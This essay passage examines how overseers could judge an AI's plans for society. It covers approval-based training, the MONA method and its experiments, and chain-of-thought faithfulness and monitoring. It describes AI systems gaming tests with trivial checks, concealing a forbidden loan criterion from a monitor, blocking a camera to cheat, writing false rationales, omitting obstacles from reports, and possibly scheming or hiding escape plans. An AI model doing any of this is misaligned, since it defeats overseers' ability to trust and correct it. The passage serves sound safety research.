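People were about equally pleased with both chatbots at first, so an overseer who relied on that impression could not have told which one was harming its customers. Training on hindsight reduced flattery only slightly, but it did far more to stop false claims about products. On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the one trained on hindsight 0.667.

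These results are a warning against approving a plan because its rationale reads well. They don't show that real outcomes are necessary, since the outcomes used in training never happened. An overseer could simulate the public assistant's effects before deciding on it and still follow the rule, provided the simulator had not read the AI's rationale.

The simulator is hard to build. In the shop, working out whether a customer would be disappointed mostly meant looking up a feature in a table, but no such table exists for a country's politics. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model give a chatbot no incentive to mislead people, because its answers don't affect those errors. But an AI could still learn to recommend whatever the world model wrongly scores well. If a simulation of public life leaves out the habit of arguing about politics, a plan that destroys that habit will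 seem harmless. Liang and colleagues say that more complicated, multi-stage processes will need simulations that adapt to events.

### The price of needing approval

Byrnes's main complaint about training on approval is its alignment tax, the capability that developers give up by using a safer method. He asks how much more powerful a rival team's AI could be if the team ignored the method. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* he accepts that the tax might be zero or even negative for the systems of the time, which were not very good at working things out for themselves. But for AI powerful enough to transform society, he suspects the tax would be so high that the AI couldn't achieve anything significant.

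His reasoning starts from how odd such an AI would be. An employee with no interest in a project still knows that he will see his boss next week and that someone may reply to his email. An AI trained purely on approval would care only about how its next proposal would look to an auditor, so it would write each email without considering what might happen after it pressed send.

Suppose this AI is designing an aircraft and proposes to ask the bolt supplier at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. The auditor hasn't worked on the design, so she can't tell whether the question matters. The AI doesn't care whether the aircraft ever flies, so even if she could be persuaded to approve the question, she would also have to rate it above thousands or even millions of similar ones that would achieve nothing. To do that, she might have to repeat much of the project herself.

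Requests for information are especially hard to judge. Byrnes imagines that the AI says it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit on laser intensity and asks to buy the official safety standard for $225. The AI may really be unsure, or it may already know the answer and have learned that auditors like this kind of request. The auditor can find out whether she would be unsure in its place, but the AI may have worked out things she hasn't, or missed things she knows. Training would therefore favour requests that seem likely to resolve the AI's confusion, rather than requests that really would.

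Auditors would also reject good actions that they couldn't understand. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game became famous because it looked like a mistake to experts. Players said their teachers would have slapped their wrists for playing in the program's style. Byrnes thinks that training on approval rules out such actions, and that thorough audits with AI help would reduce the loss but not eliminate it.

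Go also shows that a good result can be much easier to recognise than a good move. To reward AlphaGo, its developers needed only a rule for deciding who had won. If they had first needed to understand the merits of every move, the program might have arrived years or decades later. A speech is likewise easier to judge from the audience's reaction than from a draft.

These drawbacks are real, but they matter less for plans for a whole society than for aircraft or Go, because a government has no quick, undisputed score for telling brilliant plans that nobody understands from terrible ones. Even critics who want AIs to learn from results accept that feedback on plans lasting decades has to rely partly on prediction, because waiting would take too long. The question is whether to trust the AI to predict the long-term effects or to have people predict them with the AI's help.

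The problem with requests for information also looks different in government. If the AI proposes a survey of how people form political opinions, the overseer may not know whether the AI needs the results. But she and the public may need them to assess the plan, which can justify the survey whatever the AI already knows.

Societies already lose something in this way when they supervise capable people. A gifted engineer has to explain a design to an inspector who knows less about it, and a talented civil servant spends much of her week justifying decisions to colleagues. Such supervision may waste most of what some very able people could have done, but institutions often accept the loss because they think leaving these people unsupervised would be worse.

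Byrnes would reply that human employees care at least a little about consequences, which makes them much easier to supervise than an AI that cares only about its next audit. This is a good reply when the AI is trained only on approval, but it has less force against an approval gate for a model trained in some other way. Such a model may be able to seek the information it needs and find unusual solutions, and the ministry only asks it to explain them. The drawbacks are then the delay, the loss of good plans that the model fails to explain, and the loss of the protection that training on approval would give.

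Whether an overseer should reject plans she can't understand depends on how bad a mistake could be. Suppose, with invented figures, that nine in ten of these plans are good and gain 1 unit of benefit each, while the tenth fails and loses L units. Accepting all of them gains 0.9 − 0.1L units per plan on average. If people can reverse a failure fairly easily, so that L is 2, she gives up an average of 0.7 units for each plan she rejects. If the failure is permanent and L is 50, each rejection saves an average of 4.1 units. This supports strict approval for the few plans that can't be undone and much lighter review for the rest. The calculation also depends on her knowing that nine in ten are good, which she could learn only from a long record of results.

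### An AI with the wrong aims

A reliable way to assess plans would still not show what the AI is trying to do. In Karnofsky's version, each printed proposal comes out of hidden thinking. Byrnes therefore says the method's appeal comes from confusing the plan, which is what developers do in training, with the hope that the hidden thinking resembles the sensible steps on the page. The AI might spend hours of that thinking on how to escape, then print a plea for help to whoever reads it.

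Byrnes contrasts this with acting on the problem directly. Developers could stage tempting opportunities to misbehave and penalise the AI for taking them. They would also need to make sure it learned to dislike scheming, not just being caught. He offers this as a possible direction but doesn't claim anyone knows how to do it.

Byrnes's deeper worry is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns an aim that fits its training but leads it to act in unwanted ways in new situations. He argues that an AI would probably come to care about the distant future even if it were rewarded only for its next proposal. The auditor approves proposals partly because of what she expects to follow from them, so the AI can predict her verdict better if it forms its own expectations about the future. Proposals that the AI expects to lead to good futures, by her standards, will tend to get high approval. Training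 may therefore leave the AI with preferences about the future itself.

Training would discourage the AI's long-term preferences if they ever made it accept lower approval now for something it wanted later, but usually they wouldn't. When those preferences lead to proposals that win approval, each reward also strengthens the preferences. They conflict with winning approval only in unfamiliar situations, and a very capable AI might act on them successfully the first time this happened, before any penalty could correct it. Byrnes adds that learning to think well before each proposal teaches many of the skills this would require, including planning, inventing new strategies and anticipating how an auditor will react.

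The AI behind the public assistant might learn in training that auditors favour services citizens trust, and come to want citizens to trust AI services. For years this aim would lead it to make good proposals. But once it controlled a national service, it might find that people trust it most when they have nothing to compare it with. An honest search through its earlier proposals could find nothing suspicious, because all of them had been good.

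An argument from the mathematics of reinforcement learning supports part of this worry. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in situation s, and let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that an AI gives to reward one step later. Then it is possible to define a reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation and the last term uses the approval of the best action available there. Suppose that an action has an approval of 8, the best action after it has an approval of 9 and γ is 0.9. The reward is 8 − 8.1, or −0.1. An AI that adds up rewards over time values the action at −0.1 plus 0.9 × 9, which is 8 again. It therefore makes the same choices as an AI that looks only at approval. Training one step at a time doesn't guarantee that the AI thinks one step at a time. If the overseer's approval depends on year ten, an AI can do better by thinking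 about year ten.

The equivalence assumes that the AI can't interfere with its own training. It also takes the overseer's judgements as given, whereas defenders of approval care more about what happens when she makes mistakes. A small error in a long-term reward is more likely than a small error in approval to make a disastrous strategy score well, because under approval she would have to approve the disastrous actions as they came up. For example, an AI trained to play a boat-racing game went round in circles instead of racing, which a person judging each action would not have approved of.

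Critics answer that an overseer who can train a highly capable AI will be open to manipulation anyway. For example, an AI might write a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, intending to fill the later chapters with propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the opening paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. Predicting it in detail exposes her to the propaganda, but if she predicts only roughly, she can't reward plans that depend on details, as many engineering projects do. Policies may be easier to judge without such detail than engineering projects are. An overseer can see the danger in giving one service control over political summaries without imagining what any of the summaries would say.

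Karnofsky replies, in a passage quoted in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, that harm from such aims is "noticeably less likely" than harm from training that rewards the pursuit of unintended outcomes. If he is right, developers should address the more likely danger even if they have no solution to the other. He also takes seriously the possibility that attempts to train an AI's internal workings directly will fail, and that the feared aims will never appear.

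Neither man has measured these probabilities, and their disagreement depends partly on what kind of AI they expect. Byrnes has in mind a system that learns by trial and error, roughly as a human brain does during a lifetime, and he warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models. If nearly all of an AI's training consisted of imitating human text, he would mostly accept that it would plan only in ways typical of people, but he doubts that such training could produce AI that transforms society. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning models, so there is less reason to expect these models to plan as people do than there would be for a pure imitator. This doesn't show that the models have formed harmful aims.

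For now, an overseer has no dependable way to examine an AI's aims. Byrnes favours research that would act on an AI's motivations directly, including work on how human social instincts arise, and he doesn't think training on approval would make this research easier. Even if that research succeeded, an AI with good aims could still have false theories. It might sincerely want citizens to reason well but be wrong about how ten years of summaries would affect them, and it would have to find out in much the same way as Popper's engineers.

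### Two decisions about the public assistant

An overseer who judged by results would refuse the ten-year national plan. She might instead allow the assistant to summarise only the pension debate, in a few districts, and decide beforehand what would count as failure. For example, researchers could plant an error in a summary and check whether users notice it, since the pollsters' questions can't distinguish understanding from repetition. She would stop if users did worse than other people, but if they did better, she would extend the service to another subject and be willing to use the result to train the AI. She could miss any harm that appeared only once the assistant had replaced its competitors, because people in the few districts would still have newspapers from everywhere else.

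A successful trial wouldn't much reassure an overseer who put aims first, because an AI that wanted long-term influence would have every reason to behave well while the service was small. She would want evidence about the system itself, perhaps from staged situations in which it seemed to have a chance to steer readers away from other sources unnoticed. Failing such a test would settle the question of the AI's aims, but it might pass only because it had recognised the test. Until developers could offer better evidence, she might accept the AI's idea for an assistant but have people design and run the service. The country would then lose much of the AI's speed and skill, and would still have to find out whether the idea was good.

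## Does approval in advance remove the incentive for hidden long-term strategies?

Defenders of approval in advance say it stops training from teaching multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI takes early steps to set up a flattering result later. MONA, which a Google DeepMind team published in January 2025, is the best case for testing this claim because it comes with an exact definition, a theorem and three experiments. In a blog post, Farquhar and colleagues say the method aims to produce agents whose long-term plans follow strategies that humans can predict.

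### Rewarding one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores a whole sequence of actions. If r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ the reward for the second and so on, training looks for the behaviour that maximises

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is again the weight on reward one step later. Rewards from late in the sequence therefore strengthen the early actions that made them possible. A chess program learns in this way to give up a piece for a better position, and an AI could learn in the same way to tamper with whatever is going to measure it.

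Myopic training sets γ to 0. When training adjusts the first step only r₁ counts, and when it adjusts the second only r₂ counts. On its own this would tend to produce an AI that is hopeless at long jobs, since reading the background material or drafting a questionnaire earns nothing on the day. MONA makes up for this by adding a term. At each step, training maximises

I + A

where I is the immediate reward for that step and A is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. She makes this estimate without observing what the step leads to. The AI can still learn to lay foundations, but only those that make sense to her.

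David Lindner, a member of the DeepMind team, told Filan (2025) that the immediate reward mostly measures outcomes and is often zero for intermediate steps. MONA is therefore slightly looser than a rule that results never affect the AI's reward, because a measured result can affect the reward for the step that produced it, but not for earlier steps. A government that wanted to follow that rule strictly could drop the immediate reward and train on approval alone.

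A two-step task shows the difference between the methods. In this example, which uses invented scores, developers are training the AI behind the public assistant. The AI first designs a survey, then writes a batch of summaries. A test panel reads the summaries and fills in the survey, and the panel's answers determine the reward for the second step. A fair survey would ask readers, among other things, to work out a dispute without help, while a slanted one would ask only how clear they found the summaries. The overseer rates the survey before anyone uses it, and she gives the slanted one a lower mark because it seems rather thin, though she doesn't suspect a trick.

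| Survey | Reward for designing it | Reward for the summaries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Fair | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

If later rewards count in full, ordinary training compares 1.4 for a slanted survey with 1.1 for a fair one, so it teaches the AI to slant the survey. The same happens for any γ above 0.4. MONA compares 0.4 for the slanted survey with 0.6 for the fair one, so it teaches the AI to design a fair survey and then write summaries that score as well on it as they can. The measured total is lower, but the survey results are informative.

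Under MONA, the overseer only had to like the slanted survey a little less than the fair one, even if she never detected the slant. For ordinary training (with γ at 1) to favour the fair survey, she would have had to mark the slanted one below 0.1, which she would be unlikely to do unless she had noticed the slant. But MONA depends on her small preference for the fair survey. If she had marked the slanted survey 0.7 because short surveys are cheap, MONA would also have trained the AI to slant it.

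Approval in advance does not remove the incentive by itself. Suppose the reward of 1.0 comes from an official instead of the panel. She has read the glowing survey and approves a proposal to expand the service before anyone expands it. If developers add her approval to the reward for the survey, the total is again 1.4 against 1.1, and the AI learns to design surveys that make her more likely to approve its next proposal. Farquhar and colleagues make this criticism of earlier process-based supervision, which often scores every step but still credits earlier steps with later scores. It therefore rewards an AI for looking good now in ways that also raise its later scores. The incentive disappears only if developers also train each step separately.

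### What the theorem covers

The paper's central theorem uses a diagram in which arrows run from an agent's action to the situation it produces, from that situation to the next, and from each situation to its reward. Under the theorem, the agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that training maximises.

Under ordinary training, an action is credited with every later reward it affects through the situations that follow, so the agent has an incentive to control all of those situations and rewards. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval for an action count. The agent has an incentive to control those two and the situation immediately after the action. It has no incentive to control later situations, because they lead only to rewards that don't count for this action.

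In the survey example, the AI gains nothing at the design stage from making the survey easy to do well on, but it does gain from making the survey look good to the overseer. This second incentive is explicit in the theorem.

The proof is short because most of the argument is in the diagram, which has no arrow from later situations back to the overseer's approval. If the approval depended on those situations, the diagram would have that arrow, and the AI would again have an incentive to control them.

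The theorem also concerns what training rewards, which may differ from what the trained AI wants. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model given a "character" by its developers might pursue reward hacks that its training never encouraged. So the theorem doesn't resolve Byrnes's worry that training on approval could leave an AI with its own preferences about the future.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee how the AI will behave. A first step that wins approval on its merits may happen to set up a reward hack, which the AI could then complete by accident. The paper includes a small invented problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, so looking less far ahead doesn't always mean earning less reward. This prevented the team from proving that MONA excludes any particular class of reward hacks. The team considers accidental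 hacks much less dangerous than those that training optimises for, since long strategies that look good and do harm are hard to find by luck. That seems reasonable for elaborate deceptions, but it is less reassuring for public policy, where well-meaning people have produced harmful programmes that looked good for years.

An AI that learns only from an overseer's foresight can still outperform her. Suppose she rates each option by how well she would do if she took over afterwards. An AI that always picks her top-rated option will, on average, earn at least as much reward as she would, and it can earn more because she doesn't always pick the best option. The proof of this assumes that her ratings are accurate and that training works perfectly.

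### Three small experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three artificial settings. In each language-model experiment, the two methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far back through the task they passed them.

The coding experiment resembles the survey example. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote code to pass them. A separate copy of the model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but the researchers did not tell it to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The code's score depended on the share of those tests it passed. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. They told the model that it was a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to improve it.

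The researchers ran each method ten times with different random seeds. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was typically writing the same trivial test ten times. When it had to sort a list of numbers, it tested only a list that was already in order, then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Agents trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on the held-back tests.

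Filan asked Lindner why MONA had worked here, since a trivial test is still correct and an agent that looks one step ahead should have no reason to avoid writing one. Lindner answered that the grader probably favoured fuller tests as well as correct ones. The team had not run a version that rewarded only correctness, but he expected that the agent would still avoid trivial tests, because the model didn't start out writing them and nothing would push it towards them. Filan doubted this, since trivial tests are the shortest and simplest to write.

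The grader's bias corresponds to the overseer's 0.6 against 0.4. Lindner argues that this bias makes the experiment more realistic, because a person who can't fully evaluate a set of tests would still find ten identical ones odd. That is plausible for tests, but it is harder to say whether an official would find the first move of a long political strategy odd, since unfamiliar proposals are common in government and many are honest.

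The loan experiment tested whether an agent would hide what it was doing. A model summarised a loan application, and was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the summary. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Over five runs of each method, the ordinary agents learned to use nationality without alerting the monitor. The MONA agents did not, and they scored about as well as possible without that information.

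The third setting was a grid of 16 squares containing an agent, two boxes and a hole. The agent was meant to push one box into the hole, and the game ended when a camera detected a box going in. The agent earned 1 for each box, lost 0.01 for each move and had at most 50 moves. If it first blocked the camera with one box, it could push both into the hole and earn 2. Penalties for moves could total at most 0.5, so an agent that looked far enough ahead would always score higher by cheating.

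Here the team could vary how many steps ahead the agent was trained to look. With accurate approval, an agent that looked one step ahead did the job properly, while one that looked much further ahead learned to block the camera. When the team added random errors to the approval, short-sighted agents did the job less reliably, and agents had to look further ahead to perform well. Even with large errors, the team could find a setting at which the agent performed well without cheating. In a harder version, where blocking the camera took two or three boxes, agents could safely look further ahead. To use this margin, a developer would need to know how many steps the shortest trick takes, which nobody knows outside a toy problem.

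Ten runs of each method with a neural network gave the same contrast. When training started from an agent that already cheated every time, MONA trained the habit out of it. This suggests that MONA changes what an agent has learned to do, rather than only keeping it from discovering the trick.

These experiments show that the mechanism works where ordinary training is known to cause trouble. The researchers designed the settings to produce multi-step reward hacking, but this failed in a fourth setting, where two agents bid against each other in repeated auctions. They had expected ordinary training to produce collusion there. The agents tried various ways of colluding but went back to competing, as they also did under MONA, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and no human gave approval in any of them.

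Independent tests seem to be scarce. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the results DeepMind had released for the grid. Ordinary neural-network agents ended up cheating 91.5% of the time, while those trained with MONA and perfect approval never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath confirmed the published contrast from the original data but did not rerun that training.

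Heath's new experiments replaced the perfect approval, which the DeepMind team had calculated from the intended behaviour, with simple statistical models that had learned from examples to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating. The best resulting agent also never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. These were small pilot runs, mostly one for each setting, with at most 3,072 training steps against about a million in the original. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the 0% cheating rate is weak evidence of safety. Longer training might have produced competent agents or brought the cheating back. Until someone tries it, the good results in this grid depend mainly on approval derived from a correct solution, and no overseer of a national plan will have such a solution.

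### Who predicts the consequences

MONA requires the overseer to look ahead, and she might reasonably want help with that. Farquhar and colleagues tested one kind of help in the loan task. They gave the agent's summary to a frozen model, which training no longer changed, and let it make the loan decision. They then used the score for that decision as the approval for the summary.

Reward hacking came back in this setup, even though training still looked only one step ahead. The agent couldn't coordinate with its later self, because a frozen model took the second step, but the agent learned to write summaries that led that model to use nationality. In the diagram, a path now ran from the summary, through the frozen model's decision, to the approval, so the agent could gain by influencing the decision.

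The paper describes six ways of constructing approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The middle column below applies them to the survey.

| How the overseer arrives at her rating | In the survey example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She predicts how she would finish the task herself after this step | She asks whether she could run a good evaluation with this survey | She gives no credit for steps she couldn't build on, however good they are |
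| She predicts how useful the step will be if the AI continues, without seeing what it does | She asks whether the survey will help the AI to evaluate its summaries properly | She may misjudge the step, and the AI gains by impressing her |
| She relies on a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | Traders bet on how well the summaries will score | Traders may foresee a high score without revealing that the survey is slanted |
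| She finishes the task herself, in a simulator or for real, and uses the result | She writes the summaries and tries them on a simulated panel | The AI can nudge her into completing a trick without realising it |
| The AI finishes the task in a simulator | The AI writes the summaries for a simulated panel | This is close to ordinary training and prevents only tricks that the simulator can't reproduce |
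| The AI finishes the task in the real world | The AI writes the summaries for the real panel | This is ordinary training |

The team expects that it is often right to judge a step by the overseer's own prediction of how useful it will be, and the main language-model experiments imitated this. Relying on her prediction is less restrictive than asking how she would finish the task, because people can often evaluate a plan they couldn't have devised or carried out.

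A government would be tempted to move down the table, because an official who doubts her own judgement of a ten-year plan will naturally turn to economists and pollsters, or set up a market. That is sensible for most purposes, but it causes problems when the experts answer a narrower question than the one she cares about. For example, a trader who notices that the survey is slanted can make money by betting on a high score, and has no reason to explain why. If the official sees the market's high forecast and raises her mark for the slanted survey from 0.4 to 0.9, MONA will teach the AI to slant surveys, even though only the traders understood the strategy she was rewarding. She could reduce the risk by paying experts for their reasons as well as their forecasts, or by asking them to predict something that the AI's survey doesn't measure.

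Simulated results carry a similar danger. Liang and colleagues' hindsight method reduced chatbots' dishonesty about products within a single conversation, a problem MONA can't solve. But Farquhar and colleagues think such feedback encourages reward hacking over several steps, so they recommend judging by foresight and dealing with single-step problems in other ways. A ministry can still simulate the public assistant before deciding whether to go ahead. The simulation could affect the AI's incentives if developers also use the result as a training reward, or if the official who grades proposals for training has seen it.

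### Overseers who learn from experience

An overseer who never sees the results of a proposal has still seen the results of earlier ones. Christiano has pointed out that people sometimes expect an action to work because similar actions have worked before, and that this reasoning is too important to leave out. He accepts that it can bring back the dangers of training on results, even when nobody judges an action by its own consequences.

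In a hypothetical example, 20 cities have tried summary services, half with fair surveys and half with slanted ones. The fair surveys show that 60% of users benefited, and the slanted ones show 90%. An official who reads the reports but not the questionnaires may conclude that services with short, simple surveys do better. The next time the AI proposes a slanted survey, she rates it 0.7, against 0.6 for a fair one, so MONA reinforces the slanted design. Neither she nor the AI planned this, but the misleading results influenced the AI's training by changing her beliefs.

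The theorem still holds in this case, because the approval of each survey doesn't depend on that survey's own results. But the theorem covers one action at a time and assumes that the overseer's judgement is fixed, although it changes over many rounds of proposals and years of experience.

Hiding earlier results from the officials who grade proposals, as with the forecast scores, would not fully solve this. They would still read about results in newspapers, and their mistaken beliefs would go uncorrected. A better compromise may be to let them learn from evidence that no AI helped produce, such as research on schools and broadcasting from before the assistant existed. That evidence will gradually go out of date, and a society that relies heavily on AI will produce less of it.

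Results can also favour some models over others through procurement, which MONA does not affect, even if no model is trained on them. If a ministry renews its contract for models whose programmes did well in surveys and drops the rest, the remaining models will tend to be those that got good survey results, by whatever means.

### How big is one step?

MONA does nothing to prevent reward hacking that takes a single step. In the coding task, some agents wrote code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. Lindner argues that the limitation is acceptable because one step gives an AI less room for tricks than ten. Over a long sequence, an agent can also drift into situations that are hard to understand, where people start to trust the numerical score more than their own judgement.

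For a plan to change a society, the answer depends heavily on what counts as a step. In the paper, a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response it could react to. If a government accepts a finished ten-year plan and carries it out as written, the whole plan is one step, even if it contains thousands of decisions.

The survey example shows what can happen when steps merge. This time the AI submits the survey and the summaries as one package, and the panel's verdict counts toward the package's immediate reward. The slanted package earns 1.4 and the fair one 1.1, so MONA now trains the AI to slant the survey, as ordinary training did. Leaving out the panel's verdict would remove this reward, but the overseer would then have to notice, in a long document, that one chapter makes another look better than it is.

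Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately, and well below the size that could do unacceptable harm. They add that this may severely constrain AI far beyond human ability. If the public assistant spread across the country at an even pace, each yearly approval would cover 5 million new users, which is more than the population of many countries, and the year may include an election.

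Splitting the plan would still help. When the overseer judges the AI's new proposal in year three, she can take account of everything that has happened so far, but she doesn't go back and raise the reward for what the AI proposed in year one. If the AI proposed in year one that the company running the assistant take over the national survey of how well the assistant works, every later review would be more favourable, and ordinary training over the whole sequence would reward the AI for that. Under MONA, the reward depends only on what the overseer thinks of the proposal at the time, so it may well be low if she finds the proposal odd.

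Smaller steps help less when harm builds up gradually. An extra 5 million users may seem a modest change each year, even as the newspapers close one after another. A far-sighted overseer should consider the whole series when she rates the first expansion, but her approval won't reflect closures she doesn't foresee. MONA removes the reward for arranging such a series on purpose, but it can't prevent one that happens because nobody, including the AI, thought far enough ahead. Some measures, such as a law abolishing a rival public broadcaster, can't be split into smaller steps.

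Developers can't train an AI by having it repeatedly reform whole countries, so they would train it on small tasks and hope that its habits carried over to large ones. None of the experiments tested whether an agent trained with MONA on short tasks still avoids long-term strategies when given a much larger task.

The DeepMind team did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They expected people to be able to detect and fix most reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm, and they advised developers to improve their monitoring before accepting MONA's lower performance. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. They warn that training against a weak monitor, like using a weak antibiotic, leaves behind the behaviour it can't detect. For example, an AI that learned to make money by sending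 malicious emails might learn to compress its code so that a scanner missed it. MONA would remove the incentive to do this, because the overseer wouldn't see compressing the code as progress.

A plan for a whole society fits the exception better than the general advice, because people may not be able to undo a failure and the assistant could change the surveys meant to reveal one. The case for using MONA is therefore stronger here than for a coding tool, if someone can divide the plan into steps small enough to judge.

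Developers used something close to MONA before it had a name, since training a chatbot on people's ratings of single replies rewards one step at a time according to approval. They have moved away from this by training reasoning models on final results. A ministry can't tell from a plan which kind of training produced the model that wrote it, so it would have to ask the developer whether rewards from later steps had reinforced earlier ones. If they had, further training with MONA might remove what the model had learned, as it did for the cheating agent in the grid, but that evidence comes from three runs on a board of 16 squares.

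## Are the stated reasons the ones that produced the plan?

MONA can remove a reward for hidden strategies, but it doesn't reveal why the AI proposed a plan. Suppose the AI chose a national assistant because dependent readers would rate it highly, but cited only better public reasoning. The overseer would then be checking an argument that had little to do with the choice, and she might approve features without knowing their real purpose.

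### How a plan and its explanation come apart

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, each about a word or part of a word. Before each token, it carries out a huge number of calculations on internal values called activations. These calculations produce the reasoning trace, the plan and, usually last, the stated rationale. The model takes the trace as input for its next calculations, so the trace can shape the plan as well as describe it.

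The trace can leave out part of the calculations without any deceit. Suppose the government's brief includes a remark that the minister favours national schemes. That remark might incline the AI towards a national assistant, even if the trace covers only newspapers and schools. People do this too. A shopper may take a jar because it is at eye level, yet sincerely say that she liked the label.

The rationale can in turn leave out part of the trace. Recent models have made similar omissions when reporting on their own work. OpenAI found its GPT-6.2 models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit obstacles they knew about, according to a passage the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. His *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that the company had earlier cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model wasn't always honest with users about what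 it had and hadn't done. Users can often check such reports against the finished work, but a ministry reading about the effects of a ten-year plan can't, because the plan hasn't been carried out.

An overseer may not need a complete account of the AI's thinking, as long as the reasoning trace reveals any problems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. A trace can include that intention even if it is unfaithful in most other respects. A perfectly faithful trace would be very hard to monitor if it were written in a private shorthand.

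### Testing an explanation by changing something

Researchers test a trace by changing something and seeing what happens, because nobody can read the calculations behind it well enough to compare the two directly.

The most common test gives a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a note that an expert prefers option D. If the answer switches to D, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful reasoning trace would mention the hint. If 200 out of 1,000 answers switch and 50 of those 200 traces mention the hint, the model scores 25%. In an early form of this test in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always A. Models then chose A more often on new questions and gave reasons that didn't mention the pattern.

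In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tried the test on models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, gives the main results. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often invented an argument for the wrong answer instead of mentioning the hint.

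The invented arguments are the more worrying result for a government, because the models wrote down a different reason for an answer than the one training had given them. An AI rewarded for plans that ministers like could learn to do the same, and its stated reasons might be quite good.

The 25% covers only cases where a hint changed Claude's answer, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of what Claude wrote was false. Following a hint also takes hardly any reasoning. Counting mentions may be too strict as well. Exame reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps even if they never mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test counted as faithful by other measures. Nobody has shown that this is true of Claude's result, but if it were, the score would rise from 25% to more than 62%.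 The score can also depend on which program decides whether a trace mentions the hint, as *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) discusses.

Researchers can also alter the trace. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut traces short or inserted mistakes, then had the model finish. If a wrong step leaves the answer unchanged, the model may not have been relying on its steps, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it without saying so. How much models relied on their steps varied widely between tasks.

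*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a more demanding test. The tester finds the factor that was decisive according to the model's reasoning trace, then writes a new prompt in which that factor is different. The trace counts as faithful if the model's answers to both prompts match what its reasoning implies.

A ministry could test an AI's stated reason without seeing its reasoning trace. Suppose the AI says the assistant has to be national because most small towns have lost their newspaper. Officials can give a fresh copy of the AI the same brief, changed to say that every town still has its newspaper. If it still recommends a national service, the loss of newspapers wasn't decisive.

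Officials can also test for a reason that the AI didn't give. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI recommends a national service in 80 of 100 runs when the brief says that the firm running it will earn a fee for each user, and in 40 of 100 when the firm gets a flat fee. If none of the rationales mentions the fee, the officials have found an influence on the recommendation that they couldn't have found by reading the rationales more closely. An AI is easier to examine in this respect than a human adviser, who can't make the same decision 200 times with no memory of the earlier ones.

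But officials can vary only the factors they think of, and an AI that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. Exame reports that OpenAI looked for signs of this suspicion in the traces of six models. Depending on the model, it found them in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes it analysed from real use of its coding tool, Codex. An AI might also suspect a test if its brief described a society in which every town has a thriving newspaper.

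### Reading traces for signs of trouble

These tests examine a sample of decisions, but a monitor, usually another language model, can read every trace. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that monitoring caught models subverting tests in coding tasks, deceiving users and giving up on problems that were too hard. The models often stated their intentions, in phrases such as "Let's hack". People can't realistically review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer, but a monitor can search the reasoning behind it for signs of intent.

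Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model would write such things down. On a sufficiently hard task, it may have to write out intermediate steps because it can't do all the work in its internal calculations. On easier tasks, it may write them out simply because it tends to. Monitoring offers much better protection in the first case, because the model can't leave out steps it needs. They also stress that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile, so they ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

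Designing a national assistant is hard, so much of the reasoning should appear in the trace. But the decision the overseer would most like to know about, leaving dependence out of the rationale, is easy and may take no more written reasoning than following a hint.

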